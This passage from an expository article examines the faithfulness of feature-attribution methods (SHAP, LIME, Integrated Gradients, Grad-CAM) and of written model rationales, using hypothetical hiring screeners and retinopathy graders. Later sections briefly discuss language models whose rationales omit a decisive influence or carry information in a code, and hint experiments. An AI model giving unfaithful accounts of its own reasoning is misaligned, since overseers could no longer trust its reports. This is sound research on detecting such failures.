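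The dispute continues, and the name "SHAP" can refer to either version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional fill-in but approximated it with independent fill-in, because conditional expectations are hard to estimate. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) refers to an "ongoing debate", while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and sets the other aside. Of the two, only the conditional version could have produced the six-point loss that the payroll chart shows for an employment gap the screener ignored.

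### A contribution is not the effect of a change

Suppose another employer requires a licence and a language certificate. Applicants who have both score 100, and everyone else scores 0. Half the applicants have the licence and half have the certificate, and having one is independent of having the other. The average score is therefore 25, and the two ways of filling in missing values give the same result.

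An applicant who has both scores 75 points above average. Knowing about either qualification alone raises the expected score from 25 to 50, and knowing about the second raises it from 50 to 100. Each qualification therefore contributes 25 in one order and 50 in the other, for an average of 37.5. Yet losing either would cost the applicant all 100 points. The same mismatch affects applicants who fail:

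| Applicant has | Score | Contribution of licence | Contribution of certificate | Effect of changing licence alone | Effect of changing certificate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | +37.5 | +37.5 | −100 | −100 |
| Licence only | 0 | +12.5 | −37.5 | 0 | +100 |
| Neither | 0 | −12.5 | −12.5 | 0 | 0 |

The applicant with neither qualification sees two equal negative contributions and might reasonably get the cheaper qualification first, which would change nothing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove more generally in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive contribution need not mean that increasing the feature would raise the output.

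Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people a model in which having both a fever and a cough raised the risk of a disease from an average of 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms. The most common answer was 30 each, which matches SHAP. This is evidence that people accept the equal split as fair, but the split doesn't help them predict what would happen if the cough went away. SHAP interaction values, which the same researchers developed, give somewhat more information. For the applicant with both qualifications, they attribute 25 points to the licence, 25 to the certificate and 25 to the combination.

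### Calculating SHAP values for real models

The Shapley formula needs *v* for every set of features, and *M* features form 2*ᴹ* sets. With 30 features there are more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP works on any model by sampling some of them. It keeps one set of the applicant's features, fills in the rest with values from a group of background applicants, runs the model on the results and averages the scores. After repeating this for many sets, it uses regression to find the contributions whose sums best match the averages. A set of *k* features gets the weight

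(*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*) ]

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of sets of that size. Sets with very few or nearly all of the features count most, because they come closest to showing what one feature adds alone or takes away when it is removed. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the contributions to add up to the exact gap. If the regression included every set, it would return the exact Shapley values. Sampling makes the results vary, which is why two runs can rank features differently, as Martens and colleagues warned.

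Tree SHAP avoids sampling the sets, but works only on decision trees and collections of them, which are the usual models in credit scoring. A tree tests one feature at each branch and gives a score at the leaf where the path ends. When a feature is missing, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. It handles all the sets in one pass through the tree by tracking what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each leaf. By linearity, it can then add the results from all the trees. Its running time is proportional to *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the largest number of leaves in any tree and *D* the maximum depth. Lundberg and colleagues explained one prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

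The calculation is exact only for this way of filling in features. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues at the lender Discover show in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) that Tree SHAP's result does not converge to either the independent or the conditional version, even with very large datasets. They built two trees that compute the same function, yet Tree SHAP ranked different features as most important for a substantial share of cases. The skills-test example shows how this can happen. For a tree that tests only *S*, Tree SHAP gives −20 to *S* and 0 to *P*. For a tree that tests *P* first and *S* second, with the same score for every combination, it gives −10 to each, because that tree's branch counts record that nobody from district 0 passed.

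A later version, interventional Tree SHAP, uses independent fill-in and gives the same values for both trees. It compares the applicant with each member of a background group. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains why this is fast. A case reaches a leaf only if it meets every condition on the path, so each path works like the two-qualification example. Features not on the path contribute nothing.

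Someone still has to choose the background group. If the employer uses only successful applicants, all of whom score 80, the rejected applicant's failed test contributes −40 instead of −20. Both figures are correct, but an explanation is hard to interpret if it leaves out the background group.

### LIME, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near one case. It makes altered versions of the case, for example by deleting words from a cover letter, and runs the model on them. It then fits the formula by regression, giving more weight to versions closer to the original, and the coefficients are the explanation. The user chooses how quickly the weight falls with distance. For the applicant with a licence and a certificate, suppose LIME gives equal weight to all four combinations of keeping or removing each qualification. Each qualification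 then gets a coefficient of 50. If the combination with both removed gets almost no weight, the coefficients approach 100. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings are chosen heuristically and do not recover Shapley values.

Integrated Gradients is for models such as neural networks, whose output changes smoothly with the input. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input *x′* to the actual input *x* and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way:

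(*xᵢ* − *xᵢ′*) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* ] dα

The user chooses the baseline, and many implementations use all zeros, which for an image usually means a black picture. Any input equal to its baseline value gets no credit, so a black pixel gets none even if darkness there is a sign of disease. With the same baseline, the explanation would attribute none of a rejection to a failed skills test coded as 0.

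Grad-CAM produces a heat map for an image classifier. These networks process a picture in layers, and each layer contains a set of grids that record where certain patterns occur. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the predicted class depends on each grid in a layer chosen by the user, combines the grids weighted by that dependence, and stretches the result over the picture. Early layers keep fine detail but respond to simple patterns such as edges, while late layers respond to more meaningful patterns at low resolution. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last such layer reduces a picture of 224 × 224 pixels to a grid of 7 × 7, so each cell covers an area much larger than a tiny lesion.

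*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these and related methods and concludes that all of them rely on assumptions. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind a study's attributions.

### How far the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much these choices matter by applying LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three other gradient methods to the same predictions on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven-feature records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features.

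On news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position, though less strict measures showed more agreement. Across whole sentences, the correlations with other methods' rankings were about 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and 0.2 to 0.4 for Kernel SHAP. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, another gradient method, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

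Disagreement between methods does not prove that any of them made an error. The simple gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, while Integrated Gradients measures what the feature contributed relative to a baseline, and the two can differ greatly for the same model. In the skills-test example, the contributions of −20 and 0 and those of −10 and −10 are each correct under their own definitions. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods that fill in missing features in the same way can make the same mistake.

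Many users interpret the results without these definitions in mind. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on a prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate study, the researchers showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Deletion tests are a less arbitrary way to compare methods. They remove the features listed in an explanation and measure how much the output changes. Unless a rule like this is fixed in advance, an employer can run several methods and give the applicant whichever reason is easiest to defend.

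### A second model that narrates the grade

Some developers add a language model that describes the decision in words. *From Pixels to Explanations* (Khokhar, Gravino and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Image classifiers grade photographs of the retina on a five-point scale from no disease to proliferative, the most advanced stage. The best combination of classifiers agreed with the reference grades at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.934. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, produces a heat map, and a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, writes a short clinical note.

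The main prompt gives the vision-language model the photograph, the predicted grade and the classifier's probability for each of the five grades. It instructs the model to write two to four sentences in concise clinical terms, describe only clearly visible findings, admit uncertainty and not invent lesions. A second prompt instructs the model to mark six kinds of finding as present, absent or not clearly visible, then explain in one sentence why the predicted grade is consistent with them. Neither prompt includes the heat map or any other information about how the classifier reached the grade.

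The vision-language model samples the note from a distribution that depends only on the photograph, the grade and the five probabilities. Two classifiers could give the same photograph the same grade and probabilities, one because it detects haemorrhages and the other because it responds to the tint of a camera used in a clinic where most patients have advanced disease. The prompt would be identical, and each possible note would have the same probability in both cases, so a doctor cannot learn from the note which classifier produced the grade.

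The instructions against inventing lesions may make the note more accurate about the eye, but they cannot add information about the classifier. The note is also not a fully independent reading of the photograph, since the vision-language model already has the grade. Some of the prompts in the published examples push it further towards agreement by asking for findings that "support this grade". For a healthy retina, the prompt listed six signs of disease as examples, and the note reported that the same six were absent, in the same order. The heat map for that photograph was diffuse and partly covered the optic disc, a normal structure that the note did not mention. For a moderate case, the note stated that the AI had predicted moderate retinopathy and that microaneurysms and haemorrhages are characteristic of it. This defines the grade and would fit any photograph with the same prediction.

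The risk is greatest when the grade is wrong. The best combination of classifiers identified only 47% of severe cases on average, so the vision-language model would often receive the wrong grade for a severely damaged eye and have to write a note consistent with it.

Khokhar and colleagues compared two vision-language models as note-writers. Grading accuracy was identical, at 0.844, because the classifier had finished before either model wrote anything. On average, notes from the model trained on medical material used 70% of a list of ten clinical terms, compared with 60% for the general-purpose model. This measure counts a term even when the note says the finding is absent. Another score compared each note with a standard description of the predicted grade, which rewards the model for elaborating on a label it already has. Khokhar and colleagues caution that the notes "cannot be assumed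 to be fully faithful in every case" and recommend expert review. The prompt supports the stronger conclusion that if a note matches the classifier's reasons, it is because the note-writer and the classifier respond to the same visible lesions.

The lending systems that turn SHAP values into prose at least give the language model some information about how the classifier works. The retinopathy system could do something similar by adding the heat map to the prompt, though the map's coarse resolution would limit how much it could convey. Alternatively, its developers could withhold the grade and ask the vision-language model for its own reading. The note would then not be presented as an explanation of the classifier, but a disagreement between the two models could alert a doctor to a photograph that needs a closer look.

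## What can be proved about each kind of explanation

A positive SHAP value need not mean that raising the feature would raise the score, as Bilodeau and colleagues showed. That warning follows from a broader theorem about what anyone can infer from an attribution. The theorem covers methods with two properties. The first, completeness, is the efficiency axiom under another name, with the average taken over a set of baseline cases:

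Σ φ*ⱼ* = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)]

A method is linear if it treats features separately whenever the model does. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …, each feature must get the contribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. For such a sum, the two properties together leave only one possible answer:

φ*ⱼ* = *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) − E[*fⱼ*(*Xⱼ*)]

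Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent fill-in have both properties. Conditional fill-in is complete, but it stops being linear when features are correlated. In the skills-test example, it attributed half the shortfall to postcode, which the formula did not use.

### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a user wants to know how the score behaves when one feature moves within a small range around its present value. There are two rival hypotheses, say that the score rises with the feature or that it falls, and the user has some rule for choosing between them from the attribution alone. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability of a correct choice among all models that fit the first hypothesis. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct choice among all models that fit the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear method,

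specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves one half on each, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem needs some of the baseline cases to lie outside the small range. It also needs a class of possible models rich enough to include functions that follow either hypothesis inside the range and two-piece linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

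The proof relies on the average in the formula. Suppose the payroll screener adds up points for each feature, and fourteen months of experience earn 20 points, while past applicants earned 33 on average. The contribution of experience is −13, as in the bar chart. In one version of the screener, the points rise by one a month between twelve and sixteen months of experience. In another, they fall by one a month. The points outside that range can be set to keep the average at 33, so both versions give −13. Two more months of experience would help the applicant under the first version and hurt under the second. The same construction works for any contribution and any behaviour of the screener near the applicant. A developer who already knows that extra experience never lowers the score can rule out the falling version, but that knowledge doesn't come from SHAP.

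Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to recourse, where someone asks whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result. They also apply it to spurious features, as when a hospital asks whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted disease. Complete and linear methods cannot determine even whether the output responds to tiny changes in a feature. The plain gradient always shows this, provided the changes are small enough, because it depends only on the model's behaviour near the case.

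The theorem concerns worst-case specificity and sensitivity, so it does not imply that SHAP is wrong half the time on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. They showed that, for one-feature models of the form *axⁿ* − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time for some baselines. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval, and varied single features to measure how the outputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

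They propose defining the question first, then running the model on the cases that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, a tester draws random values from the range and checks whether the output ever changes. This test never produces a false positive. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, the chance of missing a real effect shrinks geometrically with the number of runs. Checking ten watermark pixels took roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The applicant's question about the employment gap needs far fewer runs, because the employer can rescore the application with the gap filled, several times if the scores vary between runs. But somebody has to think of the gap first, whereas an attribution covers every feature on the list.

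### When the deciding feature scores zero

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) criticizes Shapley values using a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the grade whatever values the other features take, and irrelevant otherwise. The paper presents models in which an irrelevant feature has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, even when the Shapley values are computed exactly.

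One of the smallest examples comes from Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*. With the numbers rescaled, it works as a screener. Late applications get a standard score of 40. Applications that arrive on time get 50 if the applicant has a certificate and 10 if not. All four combinations are equally common, which gives these expected scores:

| Known about the applicant | Expected score |
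|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 |
| Late | 40 |
| Has a certificate | 45 |
| Late and has a certificate | 40 |

If an applicant is late and has a certificate, lateness alone guarantees the score of 40, and the certificate makes no difference. But lateness adds 5 points if it comes first and subtracts 5 if the certificate comes first, so its Shapley value is 0. The certificate adds 10 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is +5. A bar chart of these values would show the certificate as the only influence on the score.

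Later papers found such cases beyond toy tables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the feature with the largest Shapley value is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can occur with any number of yes/no features, but leaves open how often it does. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends this result to models whose output changes without sudden jumps.

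The arithmetic in the example is sound, and a formula from Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, accounts for the odd result. Any model can be written as an average, plus a separate effect for each feature, plus effects for combinations. The Shapley value shares each combination equally among its members:

φ*ᵢ* = *fᵢ* + ½ Σ *fᵢⱼ* + ⅓ Σ *fᵢⱼₖ* + …

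For the late applicant, lateness has a separate effect of +5, the certificate +10, and the combination −10. Each feature takes half of the −10, so lateness gets 0, because its +5 and −5 cancel, and the certificate gets +5. These Shapley values divide up the distance from the average, as they were designed to. But the applicant would want to know that arriving on time would have meant 50 points and that the certificate changed nothing.

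Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva quote a defence of SHAP based on its wide use and its role in published discoveries, and they reply that popularity does not establish rigour. A better defence would be to question their standard, which counts a feature as relevant if it matters under at least one combination of the other features, even one that no real applicant has. In a screener with hundreds of inputs, almost every input might be relevant by that standard.

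Marques-Silva and his co-authors want to keep the Shapley formula but replace the expected score inside it. Their *v*(*T*) is 1 if the features in *T* guarantee the grade and 0 if they don't. Lateness then correctly gets 1 and the certificate 0. But the new values are never negative and always add up to 1, so they no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the score, or by how many points. If the output is a number, someone must also decide how close two scores must be to count as the same grade. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) connects this kind of repair to measures of voting power, which count how often a winning coalition would lose without a given member's vote.

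The repaired values are also hard to compute. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for some very simple classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that any measure that reliably gives irrelevant features zero is hard to compute for the same reason. Single decision trees are an exception. For complex models, the paper's tool, nuSHAP, checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases. When the paper compared nuSHAP's top five features with SHAP's, average agreement ranged from 0.84 on one small dataset to zero on images of handwritten digits, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The paper describes this as "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the small datasets. The disagreement counts against SHAP only if one accepts the paper's definition of relevance.

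### Additive models and trees

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that SHAP exactly recovers the structure of additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature and have no combination effects. With independent fill-in, each SHAP value equals the feature's own function at the applicant's value, minus that function's average, even if the features are strongly correlated. If a lender uses an additive scorecard, the bar chart therefore shows the points the applicant received for each feature, relative to the average for that feature. Conditional fill-in gives the same guarantee only if the features are independent.

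Yet the payroll screener in the impossibility proof was also additive. Its SHAP value of −13 was exactly right but did not show whether more experience would help. A SHAP value gives the height of the curve at one point, relative to the average. If the curve is a straight line, the applicant can calculate the slope from that value and the average amount of experience. Otherwise, the applicant needs the whole curve to see whether more experience would help.

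Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this into a general test. The user starts out knowing the grade and something about the type of model. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that was still possible given that knowledge. SHAP with independent fill-in fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, and even for additive models built from such trees, but it passes for trees with a fixed maximum depth.

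An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average and on cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If every feature is continuous, a random sample of other people almost never contains such a case. A deep enough tree can therefore put each person in the sample in their own tiny leaf and give them any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values. This remains true for any finite number of explanations. If the tree's depth is limited, it eventually runs out of leaves, and the explanations start to constrain it.

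Both halves of this result are hard to apply to real screeners. Many applicants share values such as "certificate: yes", so the negative proof does not apply directly to their files. The positive half can be weak, because a hundred trees of depth 3, added together, are equivalent to one tree of depth up to 300, and the proof for a tree that deep needs a sample of more than 2³⁰⁰ cases. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement and leave the question of how much information an explanation gives for future work.

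Exact calculation, as in Tree SHAP, does not remove these problems, because irrelevant features can still rank highest. General-purpose software adds its own errors. Huang and Marques-Silva found that, on six small datasets, the SHAP package ranked all the features in the same order as the exact values in only 113 of 3,200 cases.

### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations of black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Black boxes are models too complicated for people to follow. Günther and colleagues quote Rudin's charge that such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". Part of the case against them is that an explanation of a black box must differ from the model on some inputs, and it is wrong on those inputs. If it matched the model on every input, it could replace the model, and nobody would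 need the black box.

This argument works against an explanation that is a simplified copy of the model, such as a short list of rules meant to reproduce all its grades. A copy that matches the screener on 95% of applications is wrong about one in twenty, and a rejected applicant can't tell from the rules whether theirs is among them. But many explanations are much narrower. "This application would have scored 46 without the gap" can be exactly true of a model with billions of weights, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model. The argument proves only that an explanation simpler than the model must be incomplete.

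The way people use incomplete explanations gives better support for Rudin's position. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a risk factor's contribution to predict what would happen if the patient were treated for it. The doctor is drawing a conclusion about a different case, which their theorem shows can be unsafe unless the doctor also knows that the model is simple. They still accept such explanations as rough guides for exploring data or debugging code. A developer could use the 95% copy to discover that the screener rewards floor-buffing, because the developer would check the suspicion before acting on it. The same copy would be a poor basis for a rejection letter, which the applicant cannot check.

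Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can understand in the first place. Bordt and von Luxburg compared additive models with more complicated ones on four datasets, including one on credit, and found that the additive models performed fairly well. On the harder datasets, at least one model with combination effects was usually slightly more accurate. A lender might reasonably accept that small loss of accuracy. The choice is harder for cover letters or photographs of the retina, because they have no ready list of readable features to add up.

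### Two paths from application to grade

A written rationale has no formula, so there are no axioms to test it against. We can still work out how the text and the grade could depend on each other.

In a grade-first design, any grader *p*(*y* | *x*) can be paired with any writer *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*). For example, suppose a writer cites short experience for every score in the forties. One grader takes off six points for an employment gap, and another ignores gaps. If an applicant gets 40 from the first and 46 from the second, the writer produces the same paragraph for both, so reading it cannot distinguish the two graders. This resembles the construction behind the impossibility theorem, but it needs no conditions on the baseline. The rationale is also less constrained than the attribution, because SHAP values must add up to the difference between the score and the average, while nothing in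 the design of a grade-first screener ties the rationale to the grader. Training might create such a tie, but only measurement can establish that it has.

In a reason-first design, the application can affect the score both through the written paragraph and directly. Suppose a reason-first screener with a pass mark of 70 writes either a warm or a lukewarm paragraph about an applicant's experience and never mentions employment gaps.

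| Applicant | Score after warm paragraph | Score after lukewarm paragraph | Share of lukewarm paragraphs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a gap | 82 | 72 | 20% | 80 |
| With a gap | 76 | 66 | 60% | 70 |

The gap lowers the score by ten points on average. Six of those points are a direct effect, since an applicant with a gap scores six points less than one without a gap who has the same paragraph. The other four come through the text, because the gap makes a lukewarm paragraph more likely. If the applicant without a gap had the paragraphs that the other applicant gets, the average would be 0.4 × 82 + 0.6 × 72 = 76, four points below 80.

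The paragraph does influence the grade here. An applicant with a gap passes after a warm paragraph and fails after a lukewarm one. The gap is also decisive, since an applicant without one always passes, yet the paragraph the rejected applicant reads mentions only experience. A tester who swaps the paragraphs would find a ten-point effect and might conclude that the stated reasons drive the score. The tester can find the gap's six-point effect only by removing the gap from the application and keeping the paragraph fixed. If the model writes a new paragraph after the gap is removed, the effect is the full ten points.

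A developer can close the direct path by having a separate model grade from the paragraph alone. Any two applicants with the same paragraph then have the same chance of each score, and the six-point penalty disappears. The four points remain, because the gap still affects which paragraph the first model writes. Select-then-predict models have the same weakness in their selector.

Experiments suggest that writing the reasons before the answer does little to make them more accurate about what caused it. Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into test questions for Llama 2, a family of language models, and checked whether its rationales were more likely to mention the words that shifted its predictions most. They scored this as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On one dataset, the largest model scored 0.30 with the reasons first and 0.41 with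 the answer first. On another, it scored 0.24 with the reasons first and 0.17 with the answer first. They used a correlation because a rationale could pass a simple check for omissions by copying out the whole application, without showing what mattered.

### When the text has to carry the work

A model cannot bypass its written reasoning when it needs that reasoning to do the task. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the computation for each token runs through a fixed number of layers. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers allow cannot finish in one pass, so the model has to write an intermediate result as a token, which enters the first layer on the next pass. Designs that feed internal activations back into the model are an exception, since they can continue a calculation without writing anything.

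Suppose a screening model has to work out the total months of payroll experience from an application that lists eight overlapping jobs. If it gets the total right only when it writes out the dates, it must be using the text for some of the calculation, and changing a date in the text should change the total. This is a much better reason to trust the text than its plausibility, but it applies only to the part of the task that is too hard for the model to do without writing. The model can take off six points for an employment gap, or react to a name or a postcode, without writing anything down, so a rationale it needs for adding up the months could still omit either.

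Even when a model needs the written text to reach its answer, the words may not have their ordinary meaning, because the text could carry the information in a code, like the selector's hyphen. A model may also need written working for a sum in one version but not in the next.

An employer can test whether the screener needs the written rationale by having it grade the same applications without writing one. If its accuracy on months of experience falls sharply, it needed the rationale for that calculation. If the scores barely change, it could have produced them without the rationale, although it may still have used the rationale when it wrote one. The scores could easily stay much the same, because many applications require no long calculation.

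## Experiments in which the true cause is planted

Proofs can show what an explanation may miss, but not how often explanations of real models miss it. Measuring that requires knowing what the model used, and one way to know is to plant a cause. The researcher adds something to the training data or the input, confirms that it changes the output, and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a tester adds the line "Recommended by the finance director" to the rejected payroll application, and the average score over repeated runs rises from 40 to 55. The added line caused the rise, so a rationale for the new score that credits only the clear cover letter leaves out the decisive reason.

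Other tests lack this ground truth. The result of a deletion test, for example, depends on what replaces the deleted words. Simulatability, or how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's decisions on related cases, can be high even if the explanation omits a cause that those cases share. Auditors use the same planting method when they inject a known bias to check that an audit tool finds it. But the ground truth covers only the planted cause, so an explanation that passes by naming the recommendation may still leave out the employment gap.

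A planted cause may be easier to report than a natural one because it is usually a single item in a known place, whereas a natural penalty for an employment gap might depend on dates, job titles and the tone of the cover letter. But a planted cause may also be harder to report, because few of the justifications in language models' training data cite a director's recommendation, and training may have discouraged the models from reporting an improper influence. A success rate on planted causes therefore can't be assumed to apply to natural ones.

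### Scrambling the model

A researcher can also destroy what a model has learned and check whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this to image classifiers by replacing the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. Heat maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as it moves back through the network, gave almost the same maps throughout. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the pixel contributions soon bore no relation to the originals, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. An edge detector produces similar pictures without using any model.

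In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The Integrated Gradients maps for these networks still followed the shapes in the images, so an analyst could have mistaken them for genuine explanations. The researchers did not test SHAP, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLift SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, does respond to randomised weights.

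Later work made the randomisation test less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that meaningless noise scores very well, because two random maps never resemble each other. Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the later layers are random. If the earlier layers do not respond to the surface of a lake in an image, that surface cannot affect the output, whatever the later layers do. In their comparison, Guided Backpropagation was better than plain gradients at identifying the regions that changed the output when blurred.

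The test is therefore a poor way to rank methods, but it can still rule one out. If a tool gave the payroll applicant the same −13 for experience after someone scrambled the whole screener, the −13 would not be evidence about the screener.

### Planted shortcuts

A model may not use a pattern planted in its training data. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that an explanation derived from synthetic data may not match an imperfect model trained on that data. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier experiment that gave dogs and birds different backgrounds. A network could classify those pictures accurately from the animals alone, so it could not be assumed to use the background.

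The researchers collected photographs of similar bird species and randomly gave each photograph one of two labels, so that its original content would be useless for predicting the label. They then altered every picture with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of it or shifting its colours. Without the alteration, no classifier could be expected to do better than 50%. About 70 of the 100 networks reached 95% accuracy, so they must have used the alteration.

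Nearly all of the attribution for these networks should fall inside the altered region. SHAP did best of five methods, but when the region covered 40% of the picture, it placed on average only 69% of the attribution there, compared with 40% for a random map. Its success also depended heavily on the kind of alteration.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although the networks used both. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar gap when applying SHAP to features extracted from a model's activations. SHAP's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a feature affected by an edit above an unaffected one, was 0.792 when the edit inserted something and 0.520 when it removed something. Guessing would score 0.5. This matters for screening because applicants often fail for something they lack. A tool can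 assign −8 points to a "no certificate" entry in a table of features, but if a cover letter doesn't mention a certificate, there is no word to highlight.

Zhou and colleagues also planted a cause in beer reviews, changing every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the others. Articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight, which some researchers use as an explanation, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Select-then-predict models did much better, in most cases picking out the articles almost perfectly. But when the researchers added decoy articles unrelated to the label, the models selected some of those too.

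### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

In all these experiments the researcher knows what to look for in the explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't know. In one task, networks estimated age from X-rays of hands, and a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background marked the images from one age group. To confirm that a network relied on the mark, the researchers added it to images that the network had put in other groups. They counted the network as reliant if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the marked group, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

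They then compared heat maps from four gradient methods, not including SHAP, with an ideal map that highlighted only the mark. On a similarity scale where scores above 0.75 are high, maps for networks that relied on the hospital tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81. Maps for networks that ignored the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

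The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about shortcuts, the median rating for a defective model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. With a warning, the median was 2 only among people who used TCAV, which measures a model's reliance on a concept that the user names.

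Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain information that people cannot see. They trained a classifier to tell whether a heat map came from a network with a shortcut. On one set of simple images it was right at least 98.7% of the time, and on another between 72% and 83%, depending on the shortcut. It could do better than chance even on images without the mark. But it had learned from 70 networks with the shortcut and 70 without it, and an employer could not build such a collection for a shortcut it hadn't thought of.

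*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger challenge. Clark and colleagues trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions: with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with one on half of each, and with none. Networks in the first condition learned to use the watermark, and their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal. Yet five attribution methods, including Gradient SHAP, highlighted the watermark however the network had been trained. The watermark's presence in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while its relation to the animal during training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly follow conspicuous structures in the image.

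That conclusion may be too strong for the networks trained without watermarks. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had a watermark, so the mark was affecting some of their outputs and highlighting it was not simply wrong. The researchers also discarded the signs of the contributions, which can make two different explanations look alike. Even so, a doctor could not tell from these maps whether a network had been trained to rely on the mark. To find out, the doctor would have to remove the mark and run the network again.

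Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that their explanation tool finds it. This check does not protect against dishonest developers, who can build a model that gives misleading SHAP output.

### Hints in the prompt

In experiments on written rationales, the planted cause is usually a hint. A researcher asks a language model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, a faithful rationale should mention the hint.

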